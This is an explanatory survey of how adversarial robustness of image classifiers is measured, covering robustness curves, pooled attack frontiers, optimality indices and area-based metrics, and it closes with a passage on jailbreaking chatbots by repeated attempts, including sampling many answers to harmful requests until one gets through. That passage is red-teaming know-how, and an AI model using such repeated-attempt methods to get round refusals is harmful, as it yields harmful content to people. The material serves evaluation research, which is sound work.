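Many defenses train a model to withstand changes up to a chosen ε. Risse and colleagues looked for signs of that choice in the curves of models trained with a combination of adversarial training and a method that pushes class boundaries away from the training images. The models for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) were trained at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about that point. Risse and colleagues did not report such a change for their models of traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images.

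They suggest that the bend could be a sign of overfitting to the threshold. Training may have moved the class boundaries so that many images lie just over 0.1 away from them. The curve would then be fairly flat up to the threshold and steep after it. A test at 0.1 alone would measure accuracy just before the steep drop, so a slightly stronger attacker would do much more damage than the test implied.

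The bend is only weak evidence of a problem. A method that trains against changes up to 0.1 isn't designed to push the boundaries much further, so some bend may appear even when the method works. Two small datasets and one training method are also too few to show how common the pattern is. Still, readers need the curve to notice the bend and to see whether another model would overtake this one at a different ε.

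### What a well-shaped curve does not prove

Suppose an attack returns exactly twice the true distance for every image in the worked example. The measured curve never rises, has no lasting plateau, and reaches zero at ε = 24, so it passes every check above. But it shows 50% accuracy at ε = 8, where the true accuracy is 20%. The checks can catch an attack that fails erratically or completely, but not one that consistently overestimates the distances.

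Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defenses would probably satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest known defenses do not. Pintor and colleagues count 13 defenses published after that checklist whose evaluations again overstated robustness. They say most researchers had neglected the advice because it was hard to apply, but that following it does not rule out overestimates. Their own six tests detect only known kinds of failure.

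The best response is to attack the model in a different way. Gupta and colleagues ran the tests of Pintor and colleagues on their PGD results, then repeated the evaluation with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. They found none of the known failures, which makes their result for large networks more credible. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that their curves are unreliable for defenses that mask gradients. A complete curve from such attacks could be too high at every ε. Even with a perfect attack, a curve from ten images would be very imprecise.

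### When ε is too large to mean anything

The formula treats the original label as correct no matter how much the attacker changes the image. That is reasonable for small changes, but a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a gray rectangle, and a model that no longer labels the image "cat" has not made a mistake.

To find out where this becomes a problem, Risse and colleagues measured how far apart the closest images of different classes are. With a perturbation of that size, an attacker can turn one real image into another whose correct label is different. The conflict begins at half that distance, because an attacker can then reach the image halfway between the two from either one. The model can give that image only one label, so at least one of the two originals must count as broken.

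| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of it, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 |

The usual limit of 8/255 is well below the point of conflict for CIFAR-10 but only slightly below it for the traffic signs. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, or about 77/255, is common for MNIST but would make perfect robust accuracy impossible on the other three datasets.

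These figures come from the closest pairs, so just past the threshold the conflict affects few images. Smaller changes may still invalidate the label. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, although few would have turned into a real image of another class.

The far right of the curve is therefore useful for checking the attack, but not very useful for judging the model. A mean distance, or any other measure based on the whole area under the curve, still includes that part, so a model can score better by keeping its original label on images in which a person would no longer see the original object.

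## How are many attacks pooled into one worst-case curve?

An evaluator who runs several minimum-norm attacks gets several distances for each image. Keeping only the lowest distance for each image produces a pooled curve, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. It shows the worst case across these attacks at every perturbation size.

The frontier comes from *AttackBench*, which uses it to rank attacks instead of defenses. An attack ranks highly if its curve lies close to the curve of the whole pool.

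### From distances to an index

Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and two attacks return these distances in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

At ε = 4, robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but the frontier is at 40% because only images 4 and 5 withstand both.

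*AttackBench* summarizes a curve by the area under it, called the area under the robustness evaluation curve, or AUREC:

AUREC(a) = the integral of ρₐ(ε) from ε = 0 to ε = ε_min.

Here ρₐ(ε) is the robust accuracy measured with attack a, and ε_min is the smallest perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero, which is 10 in the example. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The area equals the mean distance, with any distance above ε_min counted as ε_min. The area is 5.8 for A (counting its distance of 12 as 10), 6.2 for B, and 5.0 for the frontier.

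Areas from different models are not comparable, because a more accurate or more robust model has a larger area under any attack. *AttackBench* therefore rescales them. Scionis and colleagues call the result the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI:

AOI(a) = (ρ(0) × ε_min − AUREC(a)) / (ρ(0) × ε_min − AUREC(frontier)).

The term ρ(0) is the model's accuracy with no attack. Multiplying it by ε_min gives the area of a rectangle, which is the area under the curve for an attack that never breaks an image within that range. The numerator is the area that attack a removes from this rectangle, and the denominator is the area that the whole pool removes. An attack that breaks no images in the range scores 0, and one that matches the pool on every image scores 1, or 100%. In the example, A scores (10 − 5.8)/(10 − 5) = 0.84 and B scores 0.76. Attacks are ranked overall by their average score across several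 models.

### The same attack in different software

*AttackBench* covers 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations, because several software libraries have their own version of each attack. It tests them on nine models with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counts every query, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found.

No attack averaged 100% under any norm. On CIFAR-10, the best average was 97.6% for ℓ∞ and 92.9% for ℓ2, so other attacks sometimes found smaller perturbations than the top attack did.

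Versions of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. APGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, its original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation sizes. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Those two versions used different measures of the model's error by default. Reporting only that APGD was used therefore leaves the strength of the attack uncertain.

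These scores compare default settings under one query limit, and some of the weak versions might do well with better settings. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) present the ranking in *Evaluating the Evaluators* as a way to choose the most reliable attack for later evaluations. Scionis and colleagues argue that one attack is not enough, since none comes equally close to the frontier on every image and model. They also object to giving each attack the same number of queries, because some attacks rarely improve after their first 100 or 200.

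### Dividing a budget among attacks

Running every attack in a large pool takes a lot of computation. For ℓ∞, the pool of Scionis and colleagues contains three attack methods, one of which comes in two versions with different measures of error. Each of these four attacks has an ordinary run, five restarts from random points, and nine targeted runs, which push the image toward one of the nine wrong classes the model considers most likely. At 1,000 queries each, these 60 runs would take 60,000 queries per image.

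Scionis and colleagues wanted to get close to the same frontier with a much smaller budget. They first did all the runs on a set of models and recorded the best distance every ten queries. These records show what any run would have achieved with a smaller budget, so they could compare different ways of dividing the queries without attacking the models again. There are far too many divisions to compare them all, so they used a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step:

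1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. List every affordable upgrade. An upgrade raises one run's budget to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000. A restart can receive queries only if the ordinary run of that attack already has some, and a targeted run cannot receive more than the run aimed at the next more likely class.
3. For each upgrade, calculate how much it would raise the combined index of the selected runs, averaged over the models, and divide the gain by the number of added queries.
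4. Make the upgrade with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or no upgrade raises the index.

Suppose one upgrade uses 100 queries and raises the index by 0.5 percentage points, while another uses 400 and raises it by 1.2. The method picks the first because it gains 0.005 points per query, compared with 0.003 for the second. It then recalculates all the other gains, because the new queries may have found the same small changes that another run would have. An attack that is strong on its own may therefore add little to the set.

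A greedy method can miss the best division, since two upgrades may be useful together but not separately. But it only raises budgets, so the selection for 4,000 queries is part of the one for 8,000, which is part of the one for 12,000. This lets an evaluator start with the smallest selection and continue the same runs later.

For ℓ∞, the 4,000-query selection uses only two of the three methods. The 12,000-query selection uses all three, but 8,700 of its queries go to random restarts. Past a certain point, restarting the same attacks from new points was more useful than running them longer.

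### Results on models outside the building set

Scionis and colleagues used 30 image models designed to be robust, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They built the selections on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. At every budget, the average index on the 13 held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the first 17.

This is good evidence that the selections were not tailored to the 17 models in the building set, but the held-out models are not very different from those. Seven of the 13 held-out models come from papers that also supplied a model for the building set. A new kind of defense could be a harder test.

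They then compared the selections with AutoAttack, whose curve they estimated by joining its results at ten values of ε with straight lines. The table shows the results on the held-out models at 12,000 queries.

| Norm | Average index, AutoAttack | Average index, selected attacks | Models on which the selection matched or beat AutoAttack's index | Same count for robust accuracy at the standard ε |
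|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Scoring AutoAttack against a frontier made from a rival pool doesn't change which attack ranks higher on any one model, because both scores use the same rectangle and frontier, so the curve with the smaller area always gets the higher score. The straight lines are a bigger concern, since they can lie above AutoAttack's actual curve and make it look weaker than it is. This could affect the ℓ∞ comparison, where the averages differ by less than half a percentage point, but it is less likely to explain the gap for ℓ2.

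The last column does not depend on those lines. The largest difference was for an ImageNet model under ℓ2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the selected attacks left 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated that model's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 percentage points.

At the standard ℓ∞ threshold, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average than the selected attacks. The selected attacks beat it on one held-out model, tied on four and did worse on eight, by at most 0.9 percentage points. AutoAttack also used fewer queries at this threshold, between 192 and 6,691 per image.

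The selections also cover ℓ0, the number of changed values, for which AutoAttack offers no comparison. They scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models at 12,000 queries.

### Rejecting a defense early

More queries can lower a measured curve but never raise it. The evaluator keeps the smallest distance found for each image, so another query can only reduce that distance or leave it unchanged. The share of images with a distance above any given ε therefore cannot grow.

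Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Suppose an evaluator has measured defense A with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new defense, B, is better. The evaluator first measures B with 4,000 queries per image, using the same images and norm. If B's curve is already below A's at every ε, another 8,000 queries could only lower it further, so the evaluator can reject B after a third of the queries. If the curves cross or lie close together, the evaluator continues the runs on B.

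The paper gives an example with two CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. At ε = 8/255, one model had a robust accuracy of 36.0% after 4,000 queries, and the other had 66.7% after 12,000. The first model's curve was also lower at all the other values of ε.

The rule can only justify rejecting B early, because if B's curve is above A's after 4,000 queries, the remaining queries might still bring it down. Even an early rejection can be wrong about true robustness. A's measured curve is only an upper bound on its true robustness, and if A hides its gradients, its true curve could be lower than B's. The rule therefore makes sense only when the attacks are likely to work about equally well on both defenses.

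### How the index depends on the pool

The frontier is the best result from a particular set of attacks, so adding another attack can change every score. In the five-image example, suppose a third attack finds a harmful change of size 3 for image 4, where the smallest so far was 6. The frontier's area falls from 5.0 to 4.4, and A's index falls from 0.84 to 4.2/5.6 = 0.75, although A's distances have not changed.

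An index of 99% therefore shows that an attack nearly matches the pool, but not how close the pool is to the true worst case. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and have published their pool so that others can use the same reference.

Scionis and colleagues pool only white-box gradient attacks, which have full access to the model, and they say the pool does not faithfully test defenses that mask gradients. All the attacks could fail on such a defense for the same reason. They would then give similar results and score well on the index, while the frontier stayed far above the true curve. The pool also has no attacks written for a particular defense. Scionis and colleagues say evaluators could add black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, because the method needs only a distance for each image.

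*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) introduces a test that measures an attack's power directly instead of comparing it with other attacks. The test works for classifiers whose final layer is linear, and the paper recommends that researchers who propose other defenses develop their own. An attack that fails the test will most likely overestimate robustness. Passing is necessary for a sound evaluation, but it does not guarantee that the attack found every adversarial example.

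### Pooling different kinds of change

All the attacks behind one frontier are limited by the same norm. Real attackers may also rotate, recolor or distort an image, which can be hard to notice even when the change is large under every norm. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) includes such changes in a grid of 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each, and tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against them. Three types limit the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the change. Two move pixels around, one shifts colors, two alter the image in the compressed JPEG format, and one limits the change by a measure of how different two images look.

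The pooled worst case over all 180 attacks would be the obvious summary, but Dai and colleagues point out a problem. If one attack is so strong that no known model can withstand it, every defense gets a pooled score near zero, and the score cannot distinguish between them. They therefore compare each model with a specialist:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (the model's accuracy under an attack) / (the accuracy under that attack of a model trained against it).

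The specialist is a fairly small network, and its accuracy is an average over three training runs. If a model is right on 30% of images under an attack and the specialist is right on 60%, the ratio is 50%. Dai and colleagues report the average ratio over all attacks and the ratio for the worst attack.

Different models had the best average (67.76) and the best worst-case ratio (3.30). Because a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that the model was right on at most 3.3% of images under its worst attack, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. However, some of the attacks were very strong, with ℓ2 limits up to 2.5, five times the usual value, and the ratio only partly corrects for this.

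Average and worst-case results could also move in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of model for longer, its average ratio generally rose while its worst-case ratio fell. They traced the fall to one attack type, elastic distortion, which moves pixels smoothly.

Their other measure, the stability constant, is meant to show whether accuracy drops suddenly when an attack differs slightly from those used in training. They define an attack's difficulty as the specialist's error rate. They pair each attack used in the model's training with any other attack whose difficulty is within three percentage points of its own. For each pair, they divide the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in difficulty. The stability constant is the largest of these ratios, so lower is better. If accuracy falls from 60% to 20% between two attacks whose difficulties differ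 by two points, that pair's ratio is 40/2 = 20.

The constant is hard to interpret because its denominator is close to zero when two attacks are almost equally difficult. The model with the best average ratio had a constant of 1,901.25. A defense trained without any attacks had a constant of only 1.75, which fell to zero when Dai and colleagues narrowed the range from three points to one. The narrower range left few pairs to compare, so a low constant can mean that there was little to test.

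*MultiRobustBench* covered defenses published up to 2022, and later work has extended it. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 21 attack types, including blur, fog and snow, and examined why robustness to all of them is difficult. They took a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes and briefly trained it further against one attack type at a time. Training against most of the weather-like and other visual effects made the model less robust to norm-limited changes, while training against norm-limited changes made it more robust to most of those effects. Across all the pairs of attacks they tested, the total loss in robust accuracy was larger than the total gain.

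The gap between average and worst-case results has also persisted. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a small study by a single researcher, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. Scionis and colleagues cover four norms with much stronger attacks than would be practical in a grid of 180, but they draw a separate frontier for each norm and include no distortions or color changes.

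## Does the full curve change which defense looks best?

The full curve changes which defense looks best only if two defenses' curves cross, because the winner then depends on the perturbation size ε. If one defense's curve lies above the other's at every ε, any single ε gives the same winner, and the rest of the curve shows how large the lead is.

### Two classifiers that trade places

Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both label a small set of points perfectly. One has a smooth boundary between the classes and the other a squiggly one. The squiggly boundary is between ε and 2ε from every point. The smooth boundary is within ε of half the points and more than 2ε from the rest.

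| Perturbation size | Robust accuracy, squiggly boundary | Robust accuracy, smooth boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 100% | 50% |
| 2ε | 0% | 50% |

Either classifier can therefore look 50 percentage points better than the other, depending on the threshold.

Curves can also cross many times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no value in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every size on one list and the second is more robust at every size on the other. Their proof places the inputs on a number line so that the two classifiers are vulnerable on different inputs.

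A small version with the lists {1, 3} and {2, 4} needs seven inputs: two at −7.5, two at −5.5, one at 4.5 and two at 6.5. The negative numbers belong to one class and the positive numbers to the other. Classifier A puts its boundary at −4 and classifier B at 4, so both label all seven inputs correctly.

An attacker who can move an input by at most 4 can push negative inputs across A's boundary but not B's, which is at least 9.5 away from them. Positive inputs can cross B's boundary but not A's. In this range, A's curve therefore depends only on the negative inputs and B's only on the positive ones, so whoever designs the data can shape each curve separately.

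| Perturbation size | Inputs broken for A | Inputs broken for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

Adding two more inputs at a suitable distance produces another reversal, and repeating this step extends the construction to a list of any length. The theorem shows that results at a few thresholds never determine how defenses rank at the others. But these data are contrived, and only experiments can show how often real defenses change rank between thresholds.

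### Crossings among real defenses

Risse and colleagues compared four ways of training a robust model on CIFAR-10: ordinary adversarial training, minimizing a "robust loss" from work on provable defenses, the combination of adversarial training and wider margins described earlier, and widening the margins for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms at once. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, converted from their error rates.

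| ℓ∞ perturbation size | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margins with adversarial training | Margins for two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error of the four defenses at 1/255 (0.38) and the highest at 8/255 (0.92). All three thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 usually test, so a paper could have reported any one of them without seeming unusual. Two of the reversals depend on differences of a single percentage point. The third is much larger: adversarial training goes from five points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind it.

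The models were small even for 2020, with only two convolutional layers, and the best of them reached 27% at 8/255, where the top models now exceed 70%. Still, there is a general reason to expect curves to cross. Developers train models against different perturbation sizes, and robustness can fall quickly beyond the size used in training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the robust accuracy of a model trained at ε = 0.1 fell from 72.98% at that size to 8.35% at 0.2. A model trained against larger changes could be much less robust at 0.1 but much more robust at 0.2.

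A crossing may also be an artifact if the attack works less well on one of the models. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200 at a fixed ε. One model's score fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while another's fell by only 2.0 points.

The strongest recent evidence comes from Scionis and colleagues, who ranked their 30 defenses with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places across those sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two.

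These counts cover most of the curve, from perturbation sizes at which nearly every model does well to sizes at which few images are still classified correctly, so they do not show that a slightly different ε would reorder the leaderboard. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. At the standard ℓ2 threshold of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 models in 8th to 14th place have robust accuracies between 66.7% and 62.2%, so a change of less than five points could move a model six places. Gaps this small may or may not exceed the sampling error of a 1,000-image test.

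Scionis and colleagues plot two crossings in full. Under ℓ2, the CIFAR-10 model they label C19 leads C9 by 70.3% to 58.9% at the standard threshold, but C9 leads at larger ones. C19 was trained against ℓ∞ changes, and C9 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. Under ℓ∞, the ImageNet model I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger thresholds.

Scionis and colleagues describe the second case as the only ℓ∞ crossing they observed beyond the standard threshold. The curves must also cross elsewhere, because a single swap cannot move all ten ImageNet models by two places.

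### One score for the whole curve

A leaderboard needs an order, and crossing curves do not supply one. Scionis and colleagues propose to rank models by the area under the curve instead of its height at one ε. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares each model with a composite of the best results in the pool. For every image, they take the smallest harmful change found for each model and keep the largest of these distances. The resulting curve is the defense frontier, and

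DOI(f) = (area under the curve of model f) / (area under the defense frontier).

Both areas run from ε = 0 to the value of ε at which the frontier reaches zero. A model scores 100% only if it matches the best model in the pool on every image.

Here is the calculation for a pool of two models, P and Q, and five images, with distances in units of 1/255.

| Image | Model P | Model Q | Defense frontier |
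|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean distance | 4.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The areas are again the mean distances, so P scores 4.8/7.6 = 63% and Q scores 6.6/7.6 = 87%. All models share the same denominator, so the DOI always ranks them by mean distance. Adding a third model could change both percentages, but not the order of P and Q.

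Q wins by a wide margin, but at ε = 3 it classifies only 60% of the images correctly, while P classifies all of them correctly. At ε = 7, Q still classifies 60% correctly and P classifies none correctly.

The ranking of the top CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ also depends on the measure. C6 ranks first by the index, with 87.7% against 83.8% for C4, but C4 is more accurate at the standard 8/255, with 67.9% against 66.7%. C6's curve must therefore lie above C4's at some other perturbation sizes, but the index does not show which. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of area-based measures and advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

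The index changes rankings more under some norms than others. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, every model's rank by the index is within two places of its rank at 8/255. Under ℓ2, C8 rises from 14th at the standard threshold to 3rd by the index, and C9 from 15th to 7th, although C11 is first by both measures. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, I3 has the highest accuracy at 4/255 but ranks fourth by the index. RobustBench's single threshold would thus order models much as the whole curve does in the most heavily studied setting, CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but rather differently elsewhere.

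### Changing the norm

Each index still applies to one norm, and the choice of norm can matter more than the choice of ε. The table shows how five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models rank by the index.

| Model | Norm used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
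| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Models do best under the norm used in their training, but C9 shows that training against several norms does not guarantee a high rank under each of them. The ImageNet rankings are more consistent across norms. I4, I9 and I10 are in the top four under every norm, even though their training used only ℓ∞ changes.

Reversals between norms can occur even for linear classifiers, where changing the norm only stretches or squeezes each curve by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. Going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides all the distances by about 1.41 for a classifier that gives two features equal weight, but leaves them unchanged for one that uses a single feature. Two curves that cross under ℓ2 may therefore not cross under ℓ∞, as in an example from Risse and colleagues.

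### An area is a choice of range and weights

Scionis and colleagues present the DOI as a ranking that needs no reference ε. It doesn't depend on a single ε, but someone still has to decide where the area ends and how much weight to give each perturbation size.

The upper end of the range matters because a model can gain area at perturbation sizes no one cares about. If the areas for P and Q stop at ε = 6 instead of 12, any distance above 6 counts as 6. P's area is still 4.8, but Q's drops from 6.6 to 4.2, so P now has the larger area. The two tie if the range ends at 7. The DOI ends the range at the distance of the most resistant image on whichever model protects it best, which is unrelated to what an attacker is likely to do.

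The weights are easier to see in the general formula that McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, adopt from earlier work on robustness:

score = the integral of a(ε) × p(ε) over all ε.

Here a(ε) is the model's accuracy at size ε, and p(ε) is the probability of meeting a perturbation of that size. The ordinary area under the curve corresponds to assuming that attackers are equally likely to use any size in the range, while the usual leaderboard figure corresponds to assuming that they always use a single size, such as 8/255. The first assumption is not obviously more realistic than the second.

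McCoppin and colleagues add another choice, a viability threshold, because in many applications a classifier is useless below some minimum accuracy. For instance, a machine that reads addresses on mail may cost more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%. They count accuracy below the threshold as zero and take the area under the resulting curve. P scores higher with a threshold of 80% (4.0 against 1.8), but Q scores higher with a threshold of 50% (5.4 against 4.6).

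They found the same dependence with four real CIFAR-10 models, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training against ℓ2 changes of increasing size. On the same measurements, the ordinary model scored highest when the viability threshold, the minimum accuracy that counted as useful, was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, the model trained against the smallest changes, of size 0.25, scored highest. As the threshold fell further, models trained against successively larger changes scored highest.

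### What happened when a field adopted an area

Research on randomized smoothing shows what can go wrong when the area under a curve becomes the main measure of progress. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. When the answers are more consistent, the method can guarantee the label within a larger radius. The average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero, equals the area under the curve of guaranteed accuracy against radius.

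In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) reviewed papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these papers proposed a customized model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on average certified radius alone and did not show higher guaranteed accuracy at every radius.

A classifier can have a high average even if it ignores its input. On a balanced two-class dataset, a classifier that always gives the same answer labels every noisy copy correctly for half the inputs and none correctly for the other half. Sun and colleagues compared it with a classifier that labels 90% of noisy copies correctly for every input. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier had the higher average, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies it had the lower average, and with 200 it had the higher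 one again.

They then set out to raise the average with a training method that discarded the hard images and concentrated on the easy ones. It achieved the highest average on CIFAR-10 among the methods they compared. The following table compares its guaranteed accuracy at one noise level with that of the simplest method, which just adds random noise to the training images.

| ℓ2 radius | Simple noise training | Training on easy images |
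|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 29.0% |
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.760 |

The curves cross between radii of 0.25 and 0.5. The second model is better at large radii, so it is the better choice for someone who needs guarantees there. The average makes it look better overall, but it is worse at small radii and gets more images wrong without any attack.

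Part of this problem is specific to smoothing, where the guaranteed radius grows extremely fast as the answers for an input approach perfect consistency. An index based on attack distances lacks this feature, but a developer could still raise it by making easy images harder to attack while giving up on difficult ones, as with Q in the example. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at a range of radii and encourage methods that do better at all of them. A model whose curve is higher everywhere also scores higher under every choice of range and weights.

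### When a single threshold is the right question

Sometimes the application determines the threshold. A buyer who needs correct labels for changes of up to 4/255, and can catch larger ones by other means, has no reason to choose a model for its accuracy at 16/255. It doesn't matter to this buyer if two defenses' curves cross at 10/255, and averaging over the whole curve could lead the buyer to choose the wrong model.

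Safety engineers usually set the requirement before they test the system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes how developers define a requirement mathematically and then check whether the network meets it. Its face-detection example specifies conditions such as a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the permitted range of inputs and the acceptable failure rate before any test. They take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

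Fixing the threshold in advance prevents developers from choosing a flattering one. However, Levy and Perl's method covers random disturbances and explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. Engineers can often measure how large random disturbances get, whereas an attacker can choose a change just over the limit. For security, a threshold is justified only if something stops larger changes, such as a person who would notice them.

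RobustBench's thresholds have a weaker basis. Croce and colleagues want changes small enough to preserve the true label, but any smaller threshold would also meet that requirement. A better argument for their approach is that they test models on the kind of change used in training. They cite criticism that an earlier benchmark used excessively large changes and tested defenses against kinds of change they were not trained for. By that standard, C8's 16th place under ℓ∞ is not evidence against its developers' claims about ℓ1, though it matters to anyone who might face both kinds of change.

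Even with a fixed threshold, the rest of the curve can help choose between nearly tied models. At 8/255, C18 has a robust accuracy of 51.5% and C1 has 51.2%, but C1 has the higher index, at 69.3% compared with 62.5%. C1 comes from work on training against large perturbations. Someone who needs robustness at 8/255 but is unsure whether attackers will stay within that limit would probably do better with C1.

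## How does attack success change with the attacker's budget?

An attacker who cannot make larger changes to an input can still run the attack for longer or make more attempts. A budget curve plots attack success against running time or the number of attempts.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted an early version of this curve for 16 image models. They held ε fixed and measured accuracy against the number of steps an attack takes or the number of queries it sends to the model. They give the example of two defenses whose accuracy falls to zero, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. The second is harder to break, even though the final accuracies are identical. The ranking of the defenses they tested sometimes changed with the number of steps.

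A budget curve can be nearly flat even when the defense is weak. One of the CIFAR-10 models adds random noise to its calculations. Its accuracy was 86.1% without an attack and 79.7% at 8/255 against an attack that estimated gradients from up to 20,000 queries. An attack that had direct access to the model and was adapted to the noise cut its accuracy to 23.5%. Dong and colleagues think the noise made the first attack's gradient estimates useless, in which case more queries would not have helped much.

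Someone attacking an image model on their own computer can add steps with little extra computation, so an evaluator should keep adding them until accuracy stops falling. Each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot, however, goes to a company that may notice, and success can keep rising for thousands of attempts. An attack success rate for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget.

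### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Therefore,

probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1% and K = 90, this gives the 60% that Nguyen and colleagues calculated, because 0.99⁹⁰ is about 0.40.

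They also measured this effect without a jailbreak, by sending 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an older open model. Their language-model judge counted no successes when they sampled one answer per request, but counted a success for half of the requests when they sampled 100 answers for each. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the judge may have overcounted successes. Still, a single refusal was clearly weak evidence that the model would refuse again.

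### When some requests are harder than others

The formula applies to one request. For a whole test set, the attack success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over the requests, each with its own p. This average is lower than the formula's value at the average p, because extra attempts are wasted on requests the attacker has already broken.

The table compares two sets of requests with the same success rate for a single attempt.

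| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

The two sets look almost the same at ten attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly everything in one set, but can never break more than half of the other, however many attempts are made.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two defenses protecting the same model against 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The first defense stopped 99.8% of the attempts and the second 95.6%. If all requests had been equally easy to break, the attacker would have broken about 18 of them under the first defense and 99 under the second. The attacker actually broke 12 under the first and 10 under the second.

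Under the first defense, about 20 attempts succeeded, across 12 requests. Under the second, about 440 succeeded, all on ten requests, or about 44 each. The first defense was therefore much safer against an attacker who tried once, but no safer against one who tried 100 times.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

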